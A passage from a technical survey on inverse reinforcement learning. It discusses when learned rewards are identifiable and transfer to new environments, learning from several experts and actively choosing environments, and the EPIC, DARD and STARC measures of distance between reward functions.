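Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this condition necessary and sufficient for transfer as γ approaches 1. They average Fu and colleagues' equation over the expert's actions to get (γP − I) f = b, where b is the difference between the learned and true rewards. But b is unknown, and γP − I is invertible for γ below 1, so every b has a matching f. The averaged equation therefore doesn't exclude any reward, because averaging removes the comparison between actions,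 which contained the information needed to do so.

An environment where every action leads to a random state satisfies the rank condition, although behaviour there reveals nothing about the reward. An environment can also fail the condition while its reward is identifiable. Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe three states, two of which can never be left, while the middle one leads to each of the three with probability 1/3. They conclude that AIRL cannot disentangle the reward. This is true if every action in the middle state has those same probabilities. But the matrix P would be the same if the middle state had three actions, each leading with certainty to a different state, and the expert took each a third of the time. In that case f must be equal in all three states, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant.

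Zhang and colleagues also show that a large transition matrix drawn at random almost always meets the rank condition. From this they infer that disappointing transfer results come from the reinforcement learning algorithm used within AIRL, not from AIRL itself. The inference is weak because meeting the condition does not guarantee that the reward is identifiable.

The algorithm may still matter because an entropy bonus can change the learned reward. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and colleagues consider an expert that is optimal without this bonus and a learner trained with soft actor-critic, which adds one. The learned reward then contains an extra term that depends on the expert's policy, and so on the training environment's dynamics. They recommend learning the reward with proximal policy optimisation, which they treat as free of this bonus, and using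 soft actor-critic only to train the new policy. If the expert also had the bonus, as Fu and colleagues assume, the extra term would cancel.

### Predictions that do not need the whole reward

Economists often want to predict what people would do under an untried policy, which they call a counterfactual. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), who found that some counterfactuals are identifiable even though the reward is not.

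The shaping formula shows why. All rewards on states and actions that fit a softmax expert are shaped versions of one another under the old dynamics. A prediction is therefore safe if they remain shaped versions of one another after the change. This is the case when:

- the dynamics stay the same and each action's reward changes by a known amount, such as a subsidy
- an action becomes unavailable and the others keep their rewards and effects

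Changing the dynamics or multiplying only some of the rewards by a known factor generally breaks the relation. The table takes two rewards that fit the same softmax expert with β = 1 and compares their predictions for the fork.

| Change to the fork | Probability of action 1, with a reward of 1 for leaving A | Probability of action 1, with a reward of 0.9 for taking it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 71% |
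| Subsidy of 0.5 for action 2 | 60% | 60% |
| Rewards for leaving A and B double | 86% | 71% |
| Actions 1 and 2 swap their effects | 29% | 71% |

An economist can also calculate how much the expert gains from the subsidy, though not how well off the expert is. If we count the two exits from A as one action, and likewise the two exits from B, the soft value of S is 1.24 under the true reward and 0 under the reward that equals the logarithm of the policy. The subsidy raises this value by 0.17 under both rewards.

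Real policies are often more complicated than a subsidy in the fork. A car tax cut lowers what buyers pay by a known amount, but an economist must still work out how much that amount matters to them relative to the other parts of their reward. The cut can also affect the resale market, which changes the dynamics as well as the reward.

When a counterfactual is not identifiable, economists need more assumptions. A common one is that the reward of one action in each state, the anchor action, is known. This supplies the one equation per state that behaviour leaves missing. Rawat and Rust warn that the assumption is "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor fits past behaviour perfectly but can still produce wrong predictions. This can happen even when the anchor seems neutral. In the fork, suppose the economist sets the rewards of action 2 in S, one exit from A and one exit from B to 0. The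 demonstrations then imply that the other exits also have reward 0 and that action 1 has reward 0.9, which is the same reward function that fails in the swapped fork.

### Errors that pass from one environment to the other

An observer with the right anchor still has to estimate the reward from limited data. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study how errors in this estimate affect a policy for another environment. In their example, drivers demonstrate on a closed test track, but the learned policy has to work on city streets. The observer has expert demonstrations from the source environment and recorded transitions, without rewards, from the target environment. The dynamics, the discount factor and the strength of the entropy bonus may differ between the two environments.

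The obvious method is to estimate the reward from the source data and then solve the target problem as if that estimate were correct. Any error left from fitting the source becomes part of the target reward. Hao and colleagues measure this error by how far the solution is from satisfying the source Bellman equation. Their coupled method solves both problems together, as a minimax problem in which one set of functions provides candidate values for both environments and another set is used to detect violations of the two Bellman equations.

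Near the correct solution, the coupled method behaves as if it were solving a corrected target equation:

b_target + M (I − γP)⁻¹ b_source = 0

The two b terms are the violations of the Bellman equations. P and γ belong to the source environment, with the anchor choosing the actions, and M converts source values into rewards. If the estimated source values are off by a small amount Δ, b_target changes by MΔ. b_source also changes, by −(I − γP)Δ, so the correction changes by −MΔ and the two effects cancel. Errors from estimating the source dynamics and from limited target data remain. Hao and colleagues do not claim that the coupled method is always better with finite data, since it has to solve a larger problem.

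They prove regret bounds for both methods. The bounds shrink in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving them takes 16 times as many transitions from both environments. Regret here is measured under the reward that the anchor selects, so if the anchor is wrong, more data only brings the program closer to the optimal policy for the wrong reward.

Their experiment used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 treatment combinations. The source data contained 2,500 episodes and the target data 25,000, and the anchor was to give no treatment. In the setting with the weakest entropy bonus, the coupled method reduced the mean squared error of the target state values from 83.38 to 6.74, but regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. The method was therefore much better for predicting how well treatment would go, but only slightly better for choosing the treatment.

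### Other decision makers in the environment

If other agents act in the environment, their behaviour can change even when the physical dynamics do not. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, analyse firms that repeatedly decide whether to enter a market. A firm's choices reveal only its payoff averaged over what its rival might do. Suppose entering pays 2 if the rival stays out and 0 if the rival enters, and the rival enters half the time. The firm behaves as if entering always paid 1. If the rival starts to enter every time, these two payoff functions predict different behaviour. The ambiguity resembles successor-state redistribution, with the rival's action in place of the next state.

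Liu and Lin prove that new dynamics and new rival behaviour remove different ambiguities, so neither can replace the other. In their smallest example, with two states and two actions for each firm, the payoff consists of eight numbers. The observer needs data from two different dynamics and three different rival policies to determine these numbers up to a constant. The observer can then predict the firm's best response to any specified dynamics and rival policy, but not the absolute level of its profits.

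Rivals' behaviour may vary enough to identify a payoff in principle but too little to estimate it well in practice. Rival entry rates of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 count as three policies, but telling their effects apart would take an enormous amount of data. Making the differences between policies ten times smaller increases the data needed about a hundredfold if a payoff depends on one rival's action, and about ten-thousandfold if it depends on two rivals' actions jointly. Liu and Lin examined 2,204 quarterly observations of US airline routes on which both American and Southwest appeared, and Southwest was active in 95.4% of them. Of the effects of Southwest's presence on American's payoff that were identifiable in principle, even the most precisely estimated had an interval 52.7 units wide on the log-odds scale, while American's observed behaviour varied over a range of only 8.9.

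## Learning from demonstrations in several environments

An observer who watches the expert in two environments can keep only the rewards that explain the behaviour in both. The true reward must lie in the overlap of the two feasible sets.

In the fork, let d stand for R(S, 1) − R(S, 2) and e for R(A) − R(B), as before. A softmax expert with β = 1 takes action 1 about 71% of the time in the original fork and 29% of the time in the swapped fork. The log odds give one equation each:

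d + 0.9e = 0.9

d − 0.9e = −0.9

The only solution is d = 0 and e = 1, so the expert likes A better than B and doesn't care which action it takes. The substitute reward of 0.9 for taking action 1 has d = 0.9 and e = 0, which satisfies the first equation but not the second.

An optimal expert goes to A in both forks, which gives only the inequalities d + 0.9e ≥ 0 and d − 0.9e ≤ 0. Together they require 0.9e ≥ |d|. This rules out the substitute reward too, but not the zero reward.

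### Two environments or two discount factors

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result for experts that follow the maximum causal entropy model. Their formula for a single environment gives the reward in terms of the expert's policy and its unknown value function. If two experts in different environments share a reward, the two expressions must be equal for every state and action. With n states and k actions, this gives nk linear equations for 2n unknown values. Cao and colleagues call the two environments value-distinguishing if adding a constant is the only change of reward that counts as shaping in both. In that case, the two experts' policies determine the reward up to a constant.

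The environments can be identical except for their discount factors. Suppose a second, less patient expert has γ = 0.5 and acts in the original fork. It takes action 1 about 62% of the time, which gives d + 0.5e = 0.5. Combined with the equation for γ = 0.9, this again yields d = 0 and e = 1. If the reward came from taking action 1 itself, both experts would have taken that action equally often, since neither would have had to wait for the reward. The method requires the experts to have the same reward and the observer to know each expert's discount factor.

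Cao and colleagues' condition is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a calculation on one matrix. The matrix has a row for each pair of state s and action a, and two halves with one column per state. Each entry in the left half is minus γ₁ times the probability of moving from s to that column's state under a in the first environment, with 1 added in the column for s. The right half is built the same way for the second environment. Multiplying either half by a potential gives the shaping that the potential produces in that environment. If multiplying the whole matrix by a pair of potentials, one for each environment, gives zero, the two shaping terms cancel. The same change of reward is then shaping in both environments, and neither expert's behaviour can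 reveal it.

Adding a constant to the reward is always such a change, so the rank of the matrix can be at most 2|𝒮| − 1. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank reaches this maximum. They generated 100 random pairs of environments, each with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was always 35, the maximum.

When the environments differ only in discount factor, the condition becomes the previous section's condition for identifying a state-only reward from a single expert. A second discount factor removes the need to assume that the reward depends only on the state.

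### Transfer without full identification

Some environments can never satisfy the rank condition. Rolland and colleagues show that no number of experts can identify the reward if the state includes an exogenous variable, one that changes by itself, such as the weather. An expert that likes sunshine behaves exactly like one that doesn't, because neither can affect the weather. For the same reason, the missing part of the reward does not affect which actions are best, as long as the agent still cannot affect the weather.

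Rolland and colleagues therefore also ask when two experts reveal enough about the reward for a particular third environment. They do so when every change of reward that counts as shaping in both of the first two environments also counts as shaping in the third. Watching an expert in the third environment would then add no information. Rolland and colleagues express this condition as a comparison of two matrix ranks and prove that it is necessary and sufficient.

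The two forks together do not identify the reward up to a constant, because the expert's choices do not depend on the average reward of A and B. But they are enough for any environment in which both actions in S lead to A or B, whatever the probabilities, though not for the earlier example in which action 2 ends the process at once.

Rolland and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where the wind direction was part of the state. Four experts gave demonstrations, each under a different wind distribution. The reward recovered from these demonstrations differed from the true one, but it led to optimal policies under new wind distributions as well, and a fifth expert would have added nothing.

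Rolland and colleagues also tested a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. The model had 400 states, so identification required a rank of 799, but two experts facing different amounts of fluctuation gave only 552. The recovered reward still predicted the firm's behaviour when the fluctuations were much larger. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, remaining capital and investment), the same two experts identified it exactly, including the constant.

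### Repeated inverse reinforcement learning

Amin and colleagues study a program that acts for the same person in a series of tasks. The reward in each task is again θ + R, where the program knows the task reward R but not the person's permanent reward θ. They assume that the person acts optimally and that θ depends only on the state, lies between −1 and 1, and is 0 in one reference state.

If the program can choose the tasks, it can find θ by binary search. It uses the same environment every time. In each state, one action stays there and the other moves to the reference state for good. The program then proceeds as follows:

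1. Set the task reward of each state to minus the midpoint of the range in which θ(s) could still lie.
2. Observe whether the person stays in s or leaves. Staying shows that θ(s) + R(s) is at least 0, and leaving shows that it is at most 0.
3. Keep the matching half of the range and repeat.

For a state with θ(s) = 0.6, the person stays when R(s) is 0 or −0.5 and leaves when it is −0.75, so θ(s) lies between 0.5 and 0.75. Reaching accuracy ε takes O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations. Seven are enough for an accuracy of 0.01, regardless of the number of states, because each demonstration shows the person's choice in every state.

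Amin and Singh had earlier shown that a program can do this by changing only the dynamics. Their program first finds the best and worst states by having the expert choose between pairs of states. For each remaining state, the expert then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. The program adjusts the odds until the expert is indifferent, which gives the state's reward on a scale from worst to best.

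Usually a program cannot choose its tasks. In Amin and colleagues' second setting, tasks arrive in any order, even one designed to cause trouble. The program proposes a policy for each task, and the person objects only if the policy loses more than ε. Each objection counts as a mistake, and the person then demonstrates an optimal policy.

The program keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains every θ it still considers possible. It always acts as if the centre c were the true θ. Let x be the discounted share of time that its policy spends in each state, and x⋆ the same for the person's policy. After a mistake, the program knows that

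(θ + R) · (x⋆ − x) > ε

(c + R) · (x⋆ − x) ≤ 0

The first line holds because the person objected, and the second because the program's policy was optimal for c. Subtracting them gives (θ − c) · (x⋆ − x) > ε, so θ lies on a known side of a plane through the centre. The program discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains.

With d unknown components, here one fewer than the number of states, each mistake shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))). The volume cannot shrink forever, since the program never discards a candidate that is within ε/2 of the true θ in every component. The total number of mistakes is therefore at most

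2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε) = O(d² log(d/ε))

For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,065. Amin and colleagues also prove that every algorithm makes at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case, where each task depends on only one component of θ and the program has an even chance of getting it wrong.

The ellipsoid algorithm does not need to identify θ because it learns only when it makes a mistake. If no task depends on some component of θ, the program never learns that component and loses nothing by it. However, the bound limits how many mistakes the program makes, not when it makes them. A program that has done well for years can still fail on an unfamiliar task, so the person has to keep checking its work. A disastrous policy also counts as only one mistake in the bound, the same as a policy that loses slightly more than ε.

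When the person demonstrates single trajectories instead of whole policies, Amin and colleagues start each demonstration from the state where the program went wrong, because a fresh run might never reach that state. The program collects a batch of these demonstrations before each update, which raises the bound to roughly d²/ε².

### Why exact conditions can mislead

In practice, an observer has to estimate the expert's policy from a finite number of demonstrations. Cao and colleagues note that the reliability of their method then depends on whether the linear equations are well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the policies cause only small errors in the solution. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how large these errors can be when the equations are poorly conditioned.

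Their example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also called 0 and 1. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The recovered reward is its negative, −1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. Both experts follow the maximum causal entropy model with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 75% whatever the expert does. In the second, that probability is 25%, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises it by a small amount κ.

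The table shows how often an expert in state 0 takes action 1 under each reward, for κ = 0.01.

| Environment | What the actions do in state 0 | Action 1 under the true reward | Action 1 under the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Second | action 0 raises the chance of staying from 25% to 26% | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| New | action 0 stays, action 1 moves to state 1 for good | 79% | 4% |

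The first expert is exactly optimal under the recovered reward, and the second is very nearly optimal. The rank condition holds for every κ above 0, so an observer who knew both policies exactly could identify the true reward up to a constant. But an observer who had only demonstrations would need about 200,000 visits to state 0 in the second environment to tell 50.2% from 50% with reasonable confidence. In the new environment, a program that optimises the recovered reward mostly stays in state 0. Its loss, including the entropy bonus, is about 4.81 when all starting states are equally likely.

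Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's formula for the new environment differs from the last row of the table. In it, state 0 always leads to state 1, and action 0 in state 1 leads back to state 0. That would give a loss of about 1.14, while the dynamics in the table reproduce the 4.81. This is probably a misprint and doesn't affect the argument.

Rolland and colleagues also recognise that the rank is sensitive to small errors. They give a safety margin for errors in the estimated dynamics, but it does not cover errors in the estimated policies, which cause the problem here.

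### Angles between environments

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of how different two environments are. In each environment, the reward changes that count as shaping form a subspace of the space of all rewards. Principal angles generalise the angle between two lines to such subspaces. To find them, we take the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, then the closest pair at right angles to those, and so on. The first principal angle is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constant reward changes. The second, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds.

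We can picture the rewards that nearly explain each expert's behaviour as a band around the true reward. Two bands that cross at a wide angle overlap only near the true reward, but if the bands are almost parallel, their overlap is long and thin, and a reward at its far end may be very different from the true one. In the two-state example with κ = 0.01, θ₂ is only about 0.4 degrees, so the bands are almost parallel.

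Suppose each expert's policy is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a program using this reward then loses at most

C ε̂ / sin²(θ₂/2)

in any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. The constant C depends on the size of the rewards, the discount factor and the strength of the entropy bonus. For κ = 0.01, dividing by the squared sine multiplies ε̂ by almost 100,000. C can be far larger still. With the usual entropy bonus, it contains the factor exp(2βR/(1 − γ)), where R is the largest possible reward. For β = 1, R = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor alone is about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe the result as a sufficient condition for the worst case. It is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting an actual loss.

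They also give a guarantee for a single expert, but it covers only small changes in the dynamics. The loss in the new environment is at most proportional to the larger of ε̂ and D² sin²(θ_max), where D is the greatest distance between any two rewards the observer considers possible and θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new environments. More demonstrations reduce ε̂ but not D² sin²(θ_max), so the loss may stop shrinking at a level that depends on how much the dynamics have changed.

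Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the two-expert result on a grid where wind sometimes pushed the agent one cell further. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, with the same chance of a push. A higher chance made the environments more different and increased θ₂. The researchers varied the chance from 1% to 100%, and the number of demonstrations from a thousand to a million. They then used the learned reward under a south wind, and in a windless grid where the actions had swapped effects. In both cases, the reward transferred better when θ₂ was larger, as the theorem predicts.

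### Choosing the next environment

If demonstrations are hard to collect but the environment is easy to change, the observer can choose where to watch the expert next. Amin and Singh's program chooses from a fixed list of environments, picking the one guaranteed to remove the most volume from the feasible set. They prove that this greedy rule removes nearly as much volume as the best possible strategy, with only a logarithmic factor more experiments. In their simulated mazes, one cell had a reward of 10, five had 1 and the rest had 0. Even the best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 in at least one cell.

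Villin and colleagues developed a way to measure how much each environment would reveal about a softmax expert's reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer knows β. Their information measure is the curvature of the optimal value as a function of the weights, which shows how strongly the expert's policy would respond to a small change in the reward. For a single choice between two actions with β = 1, the information about the value gap is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of the actions. In the fork, this is 0.21 per visit. In the second environment of the two-state example, the information about the difference between the two states is only about 0.2κ² per visit to state 0, which is why the observer needed so many visits.

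The value of watching the expert in an environment also depends on what the observer already knows. For each direction in which the reward could change, Villin and colleagues divide the information that demonstrations in the environment would give by the information that earlier demonstrations have given. They define the environment's information gain as the largest of these ratios. They prove that, once the observer has enough data, the loss from using the current reward estimate in an environment is at most proportional to that environment's information gain, so the environment with the weakest guarantee on this loss is also the most informative one to watch next.

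The information depends on the true reward, which the observer doesn't know, so the algorithm has two phases. In the warm-up phase, the expert demonstrates in each available environment in turn until the reward estimate is reliable. In the active phase, the algorithm repeatedly picks the environment with the largest estimated gain and updates the reward estimate after each new demonstration.

After n rounds, the worst loss across the available environments is of order 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the loss takes about twice as many demonstrations, whereas in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's analysis, halving ε̂ takes four times as many. The rate depends on how many reward components the environments can reveal, and the number of environments affects only how long the warm-up lasts.

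For an environment outside the available set, the bound has a second term for the parts of the reward that matter there but that no available environment reveals. The observer can reduce this term only by adding a suitable environment to the set, not by collecting more demonstrations.

Villin and colleagues compared their method with several others, including the environment design method that Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis published in 2024. That method looks for environments where the current reward estimate is likely to perform worst. It has no guarantee on how many demonstrations it needs, and it solves many more decision problems to choose each environment than the newer method, which reuses policies it has already computed.

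The first experiments used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations from a set of 10 environments. In some sets, the environments all differed from one another by about the same amount, and in others the amount varied. The table gives the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Equally different environments | Unevenly different environments |
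|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Actively choosing environments helped most when they differed unevenly, because taking turns then wasted many demonstrations on environments that revealed little. The theory does not predict this advantage, since it guarantees an improvement over taking turns only when there are more environments than reward components to learn. In the last two rows, a reward learned in a single environment transferred poorly, doing worse in unseen environments than a policy copied from one environment.

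The second experiment used 100 random mazes with three goals of different value. Without a warm-up, active choice reached the same loss with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100. Villin and colleagues base their claim that their approach needs up to five times fewer demonstrations on this result, but their guarantee does not cover the version without a warm-up. The warm-up used a third of the budget, and the version that included it caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

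The program often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. If the rest of such a maze is open, an expert moves at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach have the same reward.

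## Measuring the distance between two rewards

Most of the experiments so far judged a learned reward by the loss of a policy computed from it. This is easy with 20 states, but in a large environment the researcher has to train the policy, and a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward. If we could measure the distance between a learned reward and the true one, and a small distance guaranteed a small regret, we could judge the reward without training a policy.

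### Why numerical error misleads

The simplest measure is the numerical difference between the two rewards, but it can be large even when the rewards are equivalent. For example, suppose the true reward in the fork is shaped with a potential of Φ(A) = 100 and 0 elsewhere. The reward for action 1 in S changes from 0 to 90, and the reward for leaving A changes from 1 to −99. These are errors of 90 and 100, but the ranking of policies is unchanged.

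The difference can also be small when the error is disastrous. Suppose S has a third action, waiting, which keeps the decision maker in S and has a true reward of 0. The learned reward is correct except that it assigns 0.1 to waiting. Waiting forever is then worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, more than the 0.9 from going to A. A program that optimises the learned reward therefore never leaves S, and loses the full 0.9 because of an error of 0.1 in a single number.

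Comparing the total returns of whole runs is not much better. Potential shaping changes the return of every run by −Φ(s₀), which doesn't affect the correlation between returns if all runs start in the same state. But if the starting state varies, shaping can change the correlation to almost any value. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, tested this measure on a simulated point that moves along a line. The distance between two equivalent rewards came out as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

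### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues' own measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC, removes potential shaping before it compares anything. Choose a probability distribution over states and another over actions. Let X and Y be independent random states and U a random action drawn from them. EPIC replaces each reward R by its canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[ γR(s', U, X) − R(s, U, X) − γR(Y, U, X) ]

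The formula is linear in R, so we can apply it to a shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) separately. We write m for the average potential of a random state.

| Part of the formula | What the shaping term contributes |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| γ E[R(s', U, X)] | γ²m − γΦ(s') |
| −E[R(s, U, X)] | −γm + Φ(s) |
| −γ E[R(Y, U, X)] | −γ²m + γm |

The right column adds up to zero, so a reward and all its shaped versions have the same canonical form. The cancellation requires X and Y to have the same average potential, which is why they come from the same distribution.

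EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards and turns it into the Pearson distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the correlation ρ, so the EPIC distance also does not depend on scale.

The correlation depends on the weight given to each step (s, a, s'), which the researcher sets by choosing a coverage distribution. With X, Y and U uniform, the distance between the true reward in the fork and the substitute that pays 0.9 for taking action 1 is 0.35 if every state-action pair has equal weight and leads where it does in the original fork. The distance is 0.78 if all 32 conceivable steps have equal weight, including impossible ones such as a jump from the end back to S. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad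 coverage of plausible steps. Narrow coverage can miss a serious error, while very broad coverage gives much of the weight to steps that never happen.

They prove that a small EPIC distance limits the loss from optimising the wrong reward. If π₁ and π₂ are optimal for R₁ and R₂, the regret of π₂ under R₁ is at most

16 K ‖R₁‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R₁‖₂ measures the size of the reward. K is a number large enough that K times the coverage of any step is at least the probability that π₁ or π₂ takes that step at any given time. The bound holds under any dynamics for which such a K exists, so it can cover untested environments. But it is very loose. In the original fork, with equal weight on the eight state-action pairs, K is 8 and the bound for the substitute reward exceeds 200, although no policy can lose more than 0.9.

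Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. The wall was in a different place in the test maze. They learned rewards by regression on labelled rewards, from comparisons of trajectories, and from demonstrations with the two versions of AIRL, the adversarial method of Fu and colleagues. They also built a reward, Mirage, that is correct except near one rarely visited place, where it is higher than at the goal. The table gives each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward under coverage from random actions and from a mixture of random and expert behaviour. It also gives the returns, measured by the true reward, of new policies trained on each reward.

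| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | Return, training maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

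The distance clearly separates the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones, even when the wall moves. It doesn't rank the two good ones correctly in the test maze, where the reward learned from comparisons did best. With only four rewards, the result is at most suggestive, but Gleave and colleagues also report that distance and regret moved closely together during each reward's training.

### DARD

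To compute the canonical form, EPIC evaluates rewards on pairs of states that may never follow one another. The training data for a learned reward doesn't include such steps. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The reward a neural network assigns to that step is arbitrary, but it affects the EPIC distance.

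Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, DARD, keeps the Pearson distance but draws the random states from the dynamics. Let Y be a state that follows s after a random action, and Z a state that follows s' after a random action:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[ γR(s', U, Z) − R(s, U, Y) − γR(Y, U, Z) ]

Shaping cancels as before, because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. All the steps in the formula are possible except perhaps the last, from Y to Z, since Z follows s' rather than Y. Wulfe and colleagues argue that such steps are at least close to possible ones. However, the user must know the dynamics, or learn a model of them, and expect them to stay much the same.

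The experiments compared the two measures in Bouncing Balls, where an agent crosses a space full of moving balls, and in Reacher, where a simulated arm reaches for a target. One hand-made reward equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible steps and is random noise on impossible ones. The distances below use coverage from random actions, and the returns again come from policies trained on each reward.

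| Environment | Reward | EPIC | DARD | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | Shaped true reward | 0 | 0 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Noise on impossible steps | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing Balls | Regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Comparisons | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Shaped true reward | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Reacher | Noise on impossible steps | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
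| Reacher | Regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC puts the noisy reward far from the true one, even though policies trained on the noisy reward do well, and in Reacher it ranks the two learned rewards in the wrong order. DARD gets the order right, but its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 are close even though one reward leads to less than half the return of the other. Even a distance of zero does not guarantee equal results after training. In Bouncing Balls, policies trained on the unshaped true reward scored only 9.6, presumably because the task is harder to learn without shaping. None of the learned rewards in this experiment came from demonstrations.

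Wulfe and colleagues report that DARD works poorly when all the steps available from a state have nearly the same reward, as with a robot that moves a tiny distance at each step. DARD compares each step with its neighbours, so small errors in the learned reward can then dominate the result. Wulfe and colleagues don't prove a regret bound for DARD.

### STARC

Both measures remove potential shaping but leave successor-state redistribution in place, although it does not affect the ranking of policies either. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances, whose name is short for standardised reward comparison, that removes both. A STARC distance takes three steps:

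1. Replace each reward by a canonical form that is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping and redistribution.
2. Divide each canonical form by its size, unless it is zero.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

One canonical form uses the value function of any fixed policy π, such as choosing actions at random:

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[ R(s, a, s') + γV^π(s') ] − V^π(s)

Averaging over next states removes redistribution. The result is the advantage of action a over policy π, which shaping doesn't change. In the original fork, the random policy has a value of 0.45 in S under both the true reward and the substitute. Both canonical forms are therefore 0.45 for action 1, −0.45 for action 2 and 0 everywhere else, so the STARC distance is zero. In the swapped fork, the true reward's canonical form changes sign, but the substitute's doesn't.

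| Distance between the true reward and the substitute | Original fork | Swapped fork |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC (from 0 to 1), each state-action pair weighted equally | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| DARD (from 0 to 1) | 0 | 1 |
| STARC (from 0 to 2), Euclidean distance | 0 | 2 |
| Regret of optimising the substitute | 0 | 0.9 |

DARD matches STARC in the fork, but not in general. Skalse and colleagues describe an environment with three states, which the agent visits in a fixed cycle whatever it does. If two rewards in this environment are zero on every possible step and differ only on impossible ones, their DARD distance is positive, even though the choice between them cannot matter.

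Their main theorems link STARC distances to regret in both directions. Write J₁ and J₂ for the expected returns under R₁ and R₂, and d for the distance. If R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then switching from π₁ to π₂ costs at most

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U d (max J₁ − min J₁)

for some constant U. There is also a positive constant L such that some pair of policies, ranked in the same way by R₂, loses at least L d (max J₁ − min J₁). Both constants depend on the environment, but not on the rewards. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve. Any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors, so no other measure with these guarantees can be fundamentally different.

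As in the earlier argument about rankings, each reward defines a direction of improvement in the space of occupancy measures. STARC distances measure the angle between the directions of two rewards, up to constant factors. If the angle is small, a policy change that increases expected return under one reward nearly always increases it under the other.

The worst case here covers every pair of policies, including suboptimal ones. In the earlier fork with three branches, the learned reward swaps the values of the two worse actions, so always taking action 1 is optimal under both rewards. The STARC distance is still 1.11 out of a maximum of 2, because training on the learned reward can lower the true return if it stops short of the optimum. A user who is sure of finding the optimal policy could safely use the learned reward, but would reject it because of this large distance. Skalse and colleagues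 acknowledge that their definition of regret is strong and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

### Why EPIC has no two-sided guarantee

EPIC fails this standard for both the upper and the lower bound. For the upper bound, suppose two rewards for the fork both assign 1,000 to the impossible step from S to B by action 1, but one gives 1 for leaving A and the other gives −1. The best policy under each reward is then the worst under the other. Yet with equal weight on all conceivable steps, the shared 1,000 dominates the correlation, and the EPIC distance is only about 0.002. Leaving out impossible steps does not solve the problem when outcomes are random, since the two rewards could instead both assign 1,000 to one outcome of a coin toss and −1,000 to the other.

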